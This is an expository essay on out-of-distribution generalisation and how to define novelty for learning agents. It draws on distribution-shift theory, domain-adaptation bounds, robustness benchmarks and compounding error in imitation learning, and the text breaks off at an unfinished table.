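# Out-of-distribution generalisation as a measure of AI adaptability, and the problem of defining novelty for agents

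## What a claim of adaptability says

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning system's ability to do well on cases drawn from outside its training distribution. Researchers often treat it as a measure of adaptability, reasoning that a system that copes with situations unlike those it learned from can probably cope with whatever comes next. This inference is often premature, because a test score alone rarely shows why a system did well on a case that looks unfamiliar. The system may have adjusted to the case, its existing behaviour may have happened to fit, or its training data may have included something very similar. The inference also depends on what counts as "unlike" the training data, which is harder to define when the system acts on its surroundings and so influences what it will see.

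### Training, testing and the single distribution

*Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook, describes machine learning in its introduction as the study of algorithms that learn from experience, which can be data or interaction with an environment. In the simplest case, this experience is a training set, such as thousands of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model's answers mostly match the labels. The developers then try the model on a test set of photographs that they kept back. Success on the test set is generalisation, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) informally describes as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from earlier ones.

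Developers usually assume that both sets come from the same probability distribution, with each example independent of the others. The abbreviation is IID, for "independent and identically distributed". On that assumption the test set is a fair sample of what the model will meet later, provided the world keeps producing the same sort of photograph. A common measure is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = average loss on the test set − average loss on the training set

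where loss is a penalty for wrong answers. A small gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model guessing at random on both sets has a gap of zero, and that if the sets come from different distributions, the test set may simply be the easier one.

When the distributions do differ, researchers call the test out-of-distribution, or OOD. The label doesn't specify what changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about agents, for which the change from training may be in the starting conditions, the agent's view of the world, the consequences of its actions, the reward, or several of these together.

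Large language models complicate this further. Their developers first pretrain them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train them again for particular uses. The training distribution is, in practice, everything that went into either stage. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, argues that the IID assumption cannot be made to hold for such models, and that evaluators who care about generalisation should stop looking for a matched sample and choose examples with little similarity to anything the model has seen. Unlike IID sampling, "little similarity" has no ready definition, so someone has to supply one.

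### Agents, environments and memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards instead of labels. The environment is everything outside the agent's decision-making, including its body and sensors. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves from one state to another and returns a number, the reward. The aim of training is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. One run from start to finish is an episode. The standard theory also assumes that the environment is stationary, meaning that the probabilities of an action's effects in a given state don't change over time.

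The simplest policies use only the current state. A policy that also receives the history of the episode can change its behaviour after an unexpected event. Similarly, a language model can continue the pattern of a few worked examples that a user puts in the prompt. Both are in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt or the episode without changing the weights.

### Keys and doors

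*Door Key*, a small grid world in the Farama Foundation's open-source MiniGrid collection, illustrates these distinctions. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. It sees a 7 × 7 patch of tiles, each encoded as three numbers for the object, its colour and its state. It can turn, step forward, pick things up and "toggle" whatever is in front of it, which is how it opens doors. The reward is 0 for failure and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success, so quicker successes earn more.

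A hypothetical agent has trained for a long time in rooms of this kind. The keys and doors were always yellow or red, each key opened the door of the same colour, and there was often a ball in a corner that had no effect. Its developers now give it three tests.

The new-rooms test uses fresh layouts from the generator that produced the training rooms. The agent has never seen these layouts, but they come from the same distribution as the training rooms, so the test is IID rather than out-of-distribution.

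In the new-colour test, the key and the door are purple, but doors work as they did in training. Purple had zero probability in training, so these rooms lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of cases with nonzero probability.

The dead-key test leaves the look of the rooms unchanged, but keys no longer open doors, and toggling the ball opens them instead. There has to be some way through, or the test would measure nothing. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), an extension of MiniGrid, already has a milder version in which, at a chosen moment, the yellow key stops opening the door and the blue key starts to.

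Robustness means that the old behaviour still works. An agent with the habit "fetch the key, toggle the door, go to green" gets through the purple rooms without needing to notice the change. An agent that had learned to fetch only keys with the number for yellow or for red fails, although the two agents were indistinguishable during training. Kirk and colleagues give a similar example with building blocks, where the agent should understand that a new colour doesn't change the physics.

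Adaptation is a change in an agent's behaviour, caused by information it encounters during a test, that improves its performance on that test. The dead-key rooms seem to require adaptation, because the agent toggles the door with the key in hand, the door stays shut, and the agent has to treat that as a reason to try something else. But an agent with a habit of toggling every object it passes would also get out, and that would be robustness rather than adaptation.

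Unlike the other two terms, zero-shot generalisation describes the conditions of the test, in which the agent faces unseen cases with no further training on them. It can occur with either of the other two. Kirk and colleagues allow a zero-shot policy to adjust within a single episode, so an agent that finds the ball during its first dead-key room shows both zero-shot generalisation and adaptation. If it needs a thousand episodes and new weights, it has still adapted, but it has not shown zero-shot generalisation.

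The literature does not distinguish these words consistently. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, contrasts robustness, which developers can often increase by training on a wider variety of scenarios, with adaptation, by which he means permanent changes in behaviour. Unlike the broader definition above, his would exclude an agent that works out the ball trick and forgets it when the episode ends. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, uses "robustness" for performance on unseen levels, often out-of-distribution ones, however the agent achieves it. For agents built on language models, the survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) notes that the field lacks a formal definition of generalisability and a standard way to evaluate it.

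### Four things to state

The claim that an agent adapts to novelty can be checked only if the reader knows what earlier experience the novelty is compared with, whose experience that is, how difference is measured, and how the agent's response is scored.

Whether something is new depends on what it is compared with. Purple keys are new relative to a training run with yellow and red ones, but not relative to the pretraining of a language model whose data included a good deal of fantasy fiction. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which studies language-model agents that work through a computer's command line, uses a much narrower comparison, with one successful run at one task. It defines an environmental novelty as a change that keeps the task and its success criterion but breaks an assumption on which that run relied. In its example, the run saves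 its output to a certain folder, and the novelty makes the folder read-only. This definition is sensible for testing whether an agent can recover when a plan fails. It does not imply that the change is new relative to the training data, and the data for a model trained on a large part of the web very probably includes many mentions of read-only folders.

Which test counts as more novel can depend on how difference is measured. If we compare images, the new rooms may differ from every training picture, while the opening view of a dead-key room can match one tile for tile. If we compare the rules that determine what actions do, the new rooms are not novel, but the dead-key rooms are, because they break the rule the agent most depended on. Either measure also needs a threshold for how much difference counts as novel, since no two situations are identical in every respect.

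Whether a situation counts as new depends on whether the developers' experience is considered as well as the agent's. Suppose a developer anticipated the dead-key rooms and wrote a rule telling the agent to toggle every object within reach if the door stays shut. The agent then handles a situation it has never met by using a solution that somebody else prepared. Chollet therefore distinguishes generalisation relative to the system's own experience from developer-aware generalisation, which requires that neither the system nor its developers have met the situation before.

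The choice of score can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent succeeds in 90 of 100 ordinary rooms and 60 of 100 dead-key rooms, and another in 50 and 45. By success in dead-key rooms, the first agent is better. By the drop in performance, which Singh and colleagues call the adaptation gap, the second is better, because it loses 5 points and the first loses 30. They advise reading the gap alongside both success rates, for roughly this reason. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists another measure, the "adaptability delta", which is performance after a few examples minus performance with none. An agent that gets everything right without examples has a delta of zero, and so does an agent that never learns anything.

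These gaps also appear in prominent real claims. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, defines artificial general intelligence in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to ARC Prize's overview page, *ARC-AGI Series*, such a system therefore adapts to problems that it has not seen and that its creators did not anticipate. So the developers' experience counts as well as the system's, and human efficiency is the standard for the score. These statements leave open how different a problem must be from the system's earlier experience to count as one it "has not seen". Chollet's more formal definition, which the page quotes, includes prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of the generalisation, but these are hard to assess for a commercial model because outsiders cannot inspect its training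 data.

### The rival explanation

If the agent passes the dead-key test on its first attempt, it may have adapted, or its training may already have covered the case. Coverage here means how densely the training data sample the region around a test case, so a case can be covered even if nobody copied a test item. The developers might have generated ten million rooms with every malfunction they could think of, including many in which some harmless object opens the door. A ball that opens the door would then be another instance of a familiar type. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this can happen with reasoning models. A model invents tasks in the style of a benchmark and solves them, a program checks the solutions, the developers train on the successful reasoning, and the cycle repeats, for millions of tasks if necessary. With coverage that dense, the model has much less need to adapt during the test,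 and perhaps none. Chollet makes the general point that unlimited training data let developers "buy" as much skill as they like, which hides how well the system generalises.

Strictly speaking, an agent with this training may still adapt. It tries the key, sees the door stay shut and switches to the ball, so its behaviour changes in response to what it has just met. But the switch may be a routine it practised thousands of times, in which case its success is poor evidence that it could work out a kind of mechanism it had never practised. If the door instead opened only after the agent had stood still for ten steps, an agent that experiments when its plans fail would have some chance of finding this out, whereas one that has only learned "key, then ball" would have almost none. The two agents could still have identical scores on the original dead-key test.

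Whether any of this matters to the person deploying the agent depends on the job. Chollet accepts that skill at a task is a good measure when the task as specified is all the system will ever have to do. If a warehouse operator can list the ways its doors fail, training on the list is a reasonable plan, and arguably a better one than relying on improvisation. Kirk and colleagues add a safety argument for systems that do not keep learning, because when the stakes are high, somebody has to verify or audit the model, and every update means repeating that expensive work.

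The case changes when nobody can list the possible malfunctions in advance. Most deep-learning models stop learning once they are in use, as Balloch notes, and retraining them later requires data from the changed environment, where the system has usually been running badly while somebody collected it. Until then, the operator has to rely on the agent's original training and whatever the agent can work out on the spot. If the agent's test scores came from coverage, they are evidence about the malfunctions its developers thought of, not about how it will handle a door that fails in some other way.

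## Kinds of distribution shift and what can be proved about them

The theory of distribution shift is easiest to follow without an agent. A classifier receives an input x, such as an email, and predicts a label y, such as "spam" or "legitimate", and, unlike an agent's action, its prediction has no influence on what comes next. A distribution shift is then a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and the one in use. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability that a particular input and a particular label occur together, and it factors in two ways:

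p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of an input given the label.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) that does not change p(y | x). *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail that must now work for a new user. If the new user is a keen gardener, her mail will differ from theirs, but she may still agree with them about which messages are spam.

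Label shift is a change in p(y) that leaves p(x | y) unchanged. For example, the proportion of spam goes up if spammers triple their output without changing what they write.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). For example, a user who once enjoyed a shop's newsletter grows tired of it and starts marking it as spam. The correct label for the same message has changed.

These categories overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose the word "invoice" occurs in 20% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, and half of all mail is spam. A message containing the word is then spam with probability 0.8. If spam falls to 10% of all mail, the probability drops to about 0.31, so p(y | x) has changed although neither the spammers nor the readers have changed their habits. Label shift keeps p(x | y) fixed, so an operator who learns the new rate of spam can correct the filter by arithmetic. After a concept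 shift, the operator needs new labels. Unlabelled mail won't help, because a pure concept shift leaves p(x) unchanged.

The names also vary between papers. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a change in p(y) "subpopulation shift" and a change in p(x | y) "mechanism shift", so the formula is a safer guide than the name.

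### Frequency and support

Any of these shifts can happen even when the test contains nothing new to the classifier. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and that easy cases make up 90% of the training distribution but only half of the test.

accuracy on the training mix = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

accuracy on the test mix = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

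The score falls by 14 points, although the classifier is exactly as accurate on each kind of case as before. The test is out-of-distribution in the sense that its distribution differs from the training distribution, but every case in it lies within the training distribution's support. The fall therefore doesn't show a failure to adapt. Similarly, a test with 99% easy cases would give a score of 94.65%, which could be mistaken for impressive generalisation.

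Reweighting predicts the fall in advance. The evaluator takes held-out cases from the training distribution and multiplies each by the ratio of its frequency in the test to its frequency in training:

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

Easy cases get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and hard cases get 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The weighted average accuracy is 77.5%. The evaluator can calculate this from the new mix alone, provided accuracy within each group stays the same. If the real test score is 70%, the change in frequencies accounts for 14 points of the drop, and something else must account for the other 7.5.

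The method becomes less reliable as a group gets rarer. If only 10 of 1,000 held-out cases are hard, and hard cases make up half of the test, each of those 10 cases moves the predicted accuracy by 5 points. If a group has no weight in the training distribution, the ratio's denominator is zero and there are no cases to reweight. Suppose 20% of the test comes from such a group, and easy and hard cases share the rest equally. The familiar groups contribute 38 + 24 = 62 points and the unfamiliar one contributes between 0 and 20, so the total accuracy lies between 62% and 82%. More data from the training distribution will not narrow that range.

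The missing group can be a new combination of familiar features. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) studies cases with a two-valued label and a two-valued attribute, where one of the four combinations never occurs in the training data. A bird classifier's training data might include land birds, water birds, forests and lakes, but no land bird in front of a lake. Whether a photograph of that combination is outside the support depends on whether we divide the cases by bird, by background or by both. If we divide them finely enough, every new photograph is in its own group, which the training data doesn't include. If we use raw pixels instead, camera noise gives almost any pattern some tiny probability, so hardly anything is outside the support. The idea of support is therefore much clearer for groups that somebody has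 listed than for photographs or text.

### A bound on error in a new domain

For the harder case, in which reweighting may have nothing to work with, Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do. They call the training side the source domain S and the new side the target domain T. Each domain consists of a distribution over inputs and a rule that assigns labels. The learner has plenty of labelled source examples and only unlabelled target ones, and picks a classifier h from some class H, for instance all the settings of one neural network. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, the bound is

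ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where ε_T(h) is the error in the target domain, the quantity the user cares about.

The source error, ε_S(h), is how often h is wrong on the kind of data it learned from. Ordinary testing measures this.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the rate at which two classifiers in H disagree can differ between source and target inputs. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers in H. This matters because if two classifiers almost always agree on source data but often disagree on target data, source data can't show which of them to trust in the target domain. The variation distance, a more obvious choice, compares the two distributions on every possible set of inputs. It can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it also counts differences that no classifier in H could respond to.

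The divergence has the further advantage that estimating it takes no labels. The evaluator pools source and target inputs and looks for a classifier, of a form suited to H, that tells them apart. If the best one errs on a fraction e_S of the source inputs and e_T of the target inputs, the estimate is 2 × (1 − e_S − e_T). Guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 2. (Finding the very best classifier is usually intractable, so in practice people approximate it.)

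The best joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. It is small if some classifier in H has low error on both domains, whether or not the learner finds it.

As a made-up example, let the source error be 5%, let the best domain-separating classifier err on 40% of each side, and let λ be 3%. The divergence is 0.4, half of it is 0.2, and the target error is at most 28%, though the true error might well be 6%. If the separating classifier were perfect, half the divergence would be 1, and the bound would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. This may be the case for the purple keys in the grid-world example. If H includes rules that depend on colour, separating purple rooms from yellow and red ones is trivial, so the bound is useless even for an agent that copes well.

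To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on source inputs plus ½ d, by the definition of the divergence. Their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

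Measuring λ requires target labels, which the learner lacks, so the user has to assume that λ is small. No proof can avoid some assumption of this kind. Two possible worlds could have the same source data and target inputs but opposite correct labels for every target input. The learner sees identical data in both worlds and has to produce the same classifier, so if that classifier is right 90% of the time on the target in the first world, it is right 10% of the time in the second. The bound accounts for this possibility through λ. If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains but the target labels are the reverse of the source labels, the divergence is zero, but every classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

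One assumption that links the domains is that the labelling rule is unchanged, as in covariate shift. This is enough for reweighting where the supports overlap, but for an input from a region that training never sampled, it implies only that a correct answer exists and has not changed. Ben-David and colleagues make a weaker assumption about the labelling rule. They let it change as long as some classifier does well under both versions, but their guarantee is then relative to λ. They remark that the best joint classifier "explicitly embodies our notion of adaptability". Adaptability in this unusual sense is how well two domains and a class of classifiers fit together, and one could discuss it before training any system, whereas an agent adapts by changing what it does.

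The bound also seems to support training the classifier on internal features that look alike in both domains, since this reduces the divergence, but the matching can backfire by raising λ. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested several established methods on benchmarks with spurious correlations, where some features accompany the correct label in training but stop doing so later. Most methods generalised poorly to the target domain, and some did worse than ordinary training on the source data. The paper attributes this to input matching, which often aligns spurious features, such as background or colour, instead of the features that determine the label.

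A few target labels rule out the world with the reversed labels, which no amount of unlabelled data can do. In their second main result, Ben-David and colleagues train on a mixture that gives weight α to target error and 1 − α to source error. The mixed error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α) × (½ d + λ), so the relation between the domains matters less as α grows. But a large α makes training depend heavily on the small target sample. In their experiments on sentiment classification, intermediate values of α beat using only source data, using only target data and weighting every example equally.

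### The convex hull

The bound compares two distributions, but a claim of novelty is often about a single case. One possible definition for a single case is geometric. It represents each training image as a point in space, with one coordinate per pixel. The convex hull of these points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. A test point inside the hull is a weighted average of training points, and predicting its label is called interpolation. Predicting the label of a point outside the hull is called extrapolation, and this definition would count such a point as novel.

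Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed why this doesn't work. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2) / d, and to 0 if N is below it. With d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs, has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each.

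Balestriero and colleagues argue that the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing the data. Real photographs occupy only a thin, curved part of the space of possible pixel patterns, so their effective number of dimensions is small, but because that part is curved, the smallest flat space containing it can have many more dimensions. For example, one number specifies a position on a circle, yet a new point on the circle always lies outside the hull of any finite set of other points on it.

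Another reply is that the hull should enclose a network's internal features instead of pixels. One test of this used ResNet18, an image classifier that represents each picture by 512 numbers. When the hull was built from 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, it contained between 90% and 95% of test images, depending on the dataset. With 20 numbers, it contained between 21% and 52%. With 30, it contained 14% of the test images of handwritten digits, 0% of those from CIFAR and 1% of those from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

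These were ordinary test images from the same source as the training images, and networks classify such images well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that in high dimensions generalisation requires leaving the hull even when training and test data share one distribution. Defining novelty as being outside the hull therefore makes nearly every test case novel, including routine ones. It also excludes some images that are unlike any real photograph, such as the average of two training photographs, one of a cat and one of a lorry, which is inside the hull by definition.

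Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed the conclusion that networks must therefore be extrapolating. He trained a second network to compress the 128 activations in a classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the training hull. But he too found the hull a poor guide to performance. Closeness to training examples was a better guide, with closer test images more likely to be classified correctly. His classifiers were small and he used two simple datasets, so the finding may not carry over to large models.

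Closeness to the training data has its own problems as a measure. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared 50 trained instances of a radar image classifier to test whether those that placed more of the test data near the training data were also more accurate. It found a modest correlation, between 0.30 and 0.36, on one test set and no significant correlation on the others. This doesn't contradict Bonnasse-Gahot, who compared images within a single network, but it suggests that "near the training data" means something slightly different in each network, which makes closeness awkward to use for comparing networks.

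For language models, even the training distribution is hard to determine. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories that they expected to contain no typos, so that a typo would be new to it. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features, to count the features each text activated. Texts with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features than clean texts did. When they put typos into 5% of the words in the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. But a model trained on much of the web has seen many typos, so for the large models these questions are probably unusual rather than outside the support,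 though the fall in accuracy doesn't show which.

### Measuring robustness from accuracy

Most experimenters avoid defining distance altogether. They pick a second test set from a different source and look at how accuracy changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, addressed the ranking problem that the two agents in the dead-key rooms illustrated. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. To separate robustness from standard accuracy, they define effective robustness as

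ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

where β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. They estimate β by fitting a line, on suitably stretched axes, to 78 models that had no special robustness training. If β were 68% for a standard accuracy of 80%, and 78% for one of 90%, the first model's effective robustness would be +7 points and the second model's −2.

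They evaluated 204 models trained to classify ImageNet photographs under 213 conditions, and most techniques meant to add robustness added none on unmodified photographs from new sources. A high ρ can also be misleading by itself. Models hardened against tiny malicious changes to pixels had an average ρ of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but the hardening had reduced their overall accuracy so much that they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those shifted frames than the same kind of model without it.

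The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, but the gains were small. On the four new-source test sets, the best of the high-accuracy models gained about 2 points, and one model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line. This exception makes it harder to treat effective robustness as a sign of adaptability, because gains from broader training data are what the coverage explanation would predict.

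Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a close relationship between a model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on a shifted one. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. They used a probit scale, on which going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. A straight line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a careful re-creation of its test set. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing model size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger versions of one image classifier held up better under disturbances, and that their better accuracy on undisturbed images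 explained the gain.

The Ben-David bound alone would not lead us to expect this regularity. It requires the two accuracies to be nearly equal when the domains are close, but otherwise allows them to differ widely. In the experiments they often did differ widely, yet they were still almost perfectly predictable. This is compatible with the bound, which has to cover every target domain with a given divergence, including any designed by an adversary.

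Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which the line appears. Each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by a, multiplies their spread by c, and pushes their centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier trained before the shift,

Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) ≈ (a / c) · Φ⁻¹(acc_standard)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, and the discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space of many dimensions, a random push is almost perpendicular to whatever direction a classifier relies on, so it does little to favour one classifier over another. With a / c = 0.7, a classifier with 95% standard accuracy would have about 87.5% after the shift, and one with 80% would have about 72%.

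The model also gives reason to expect exceptions when the shift depends on the classifiers, as it does if someone chose it to fool them or if they were pretrained on data that contained hints about it. The shape of the data distributions matters too. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation, but it explained 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

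### Where the line breaks

The most worrying exception in the 2021 study was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the task is to detect tumours. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct label, can be enough to make the correlation negative, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be less accurate after the shift.

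The same reversal can occur in part of a test set even when models' standard and shifted accuracy have a strong positive correlation across the whole set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded which of hundreds or thousands of models classified each shifted example correctly. They searched for subsets of examples on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. In photographs from a wildlife camera at a new location, the correlation across models was 0.89 for the full set and −0.77 for a subset of 1,000. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. The photographs left out typically showed bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images. The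 table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Task | What differs in the test | Shifted examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Tumour detection (hospital 5) | Hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Everyday objects | Source collection | 2,656 | 800 |
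| Wildlife photographs | Camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Drawings and photographs | Artistic style | 3,929 | 250 |

The researchers' checks seem to me a good answer to the objection that a search for negative correlations will find some by luck. They tested their subsets on models that had played no part in the search. They also found that random subsets kept the positive correlation and that the most frequently misclassified examples showed almost no correlation, so the subsets they selected are not just the difficult images.

 

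The reversal matters in practice when a model is used mostly on such a subset. If a camera takes most of its pictures at night, the model that looked best on the full shifted set may be the wrong one to install. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that benchmarks with a clean line leave out the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are meant to test. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for predicting shifted accuracy without labels also fail when the mix of groups changes and the groups involve strong spurious correlations, but not when the groups lack such correlations.

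All of this concerns one shifted test set at a time. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues asked whether success on one such set predicts success on another. They fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on seven others at many points during training.

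Scores on different test sets tend to rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each out-of-distribution score from the score on the fine-tuning dataset's own test set, and kept the residual, the amount by which the model did better or worse than predicted. They correlated the residuals for each pair of test sets. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and neither larger models nor a different fine-tuning dataset produced a consistent pattern.

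Judged by raw scores, which model appears to generalise better can depend on the test set. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, the largest OPT model scored 76.8% on SciTail, a set of science questions, and the largest OLMo2 model scored 60.7%. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with very similar wording, OPT scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, and OLMo2 scored 69.6%.

The study covers a single task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, so it can't show that results fail to carry over in general. Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. They found no sign of outright memorisation, but the checks were mostly inconclusive. "Out-of-distribution" in their experiments therefore means that the examples come from a different source than the fine-tuning data, and the models may already have seen some of them.

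## Shift in environments where an agent acts

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, whereas the tissue images from a new hospital are the same whichever classifier examines them. Two agents that start in the same room can soon be in different situations, and one early mistake can take an agent to states it never encountered in training.

The effect is easiest to calculate for imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. If mistakes had no consequences, it would make Tε of them on average in an episode of T steps. But a mistake can lead to states the expert never visited, where the learner has nothing to copy, and in the worst case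 every later action is wrong too. The bound they give is

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

where each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1% and an episode lasts 100 steps. Without consequences, the learner would make 0.1 mistakes per episode. If the first mistake ruins everything after it, the average is about 4.9. For 200 steps it is about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs worse cases for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, in which errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode until they reach a ceiling.

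Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, these examples are added to the training data, and the cycle repeats. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the learner's performance gap with the expert grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². DAgger works by extending the training data to cover the states that the learner's mistakes lead to.

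Reinforcement learning offers some of the same protection, because the agent learns from its own episodes, including its mistakes. But a well-trained agent makes few mistakes, and a shift can put it in states it has rarely seen. In the grid world, an agent that doesn't recognise a purple key may walk past it and reach the locked door without it. If the agent then toggles the door until time runs out, it fails the whole room, although it only lacked the ability to recognise the key.

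This makes the tools from the previous section harder to use. Reweighting requires knowing how often each kind of test case occurs, and if the cases are states, that depends on the agent. To compare agents fairly, we need to describe the shift in terms of something they can't influence.

### Contexts

In their survey of zero-shot generalisation, Kirk and colleagues use the contextual Markov decision process to model how environments vary. An ordinary Markov decision process formalises the states, actions and rewards described earlier. The first state comes from a fixed distribution, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The contextual version adds a context, c, which stays fixed throughout an episode and determines everything except the set of actions. The context can be the random seed that generates a game level,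 the strength of gravity or a colour scheme. Kirk and colleagues suggest that in medicine it could be the patient, since patients react differently to the same treatment.

An agent is trained on one set of contexts and tested on another. The generalisation gap is the policy's average total reward per episode on the training contexts minus its average on the test contexts.

In the grid world, the context could be the layout, the colour of the key and door, and the mechanism that opens the door. The new-rooms test changes only the layout, the new-colour test also changes the colour, and the dead-key test changes the mechanism. The developers choose the contexts before the agent moves, so all agents take the same test even if they reach different states.

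The agent doesn't always observe the context. In a dead-key room, for example, it can discover the mechanism only by trying things. In this framework, adapting within an episode often means acting on evidence about a hidden context, which usually requires some memory of the episode. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) treats physical properties such as gravity and friction as hidden contexts and uses separate distributions for training and evaluation.

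The framework can represent a lock that jams halfway through an episode only if the context specifies from the start when the lock will jam. It also does not guarantee that training will help. Kirk and colleagues point out that one can easily design contexts in which nothing the agent has learned is useful, so a guarantee needs a further assumption about how the contexts are related, much as the Ben-David bound needs a small λ.

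### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

When a context consists of named factors, we can say how a test differs from training. Suppose that in training the developers varied the size of the room, from 6 to 10 tiles a side, and the colour of the key and door. Rooms with a yellow key and door came in every size, but rooms with a red key and door were always 6 tiles a side.

| Test room | Relation to training | Type of test |
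|---|---|---|
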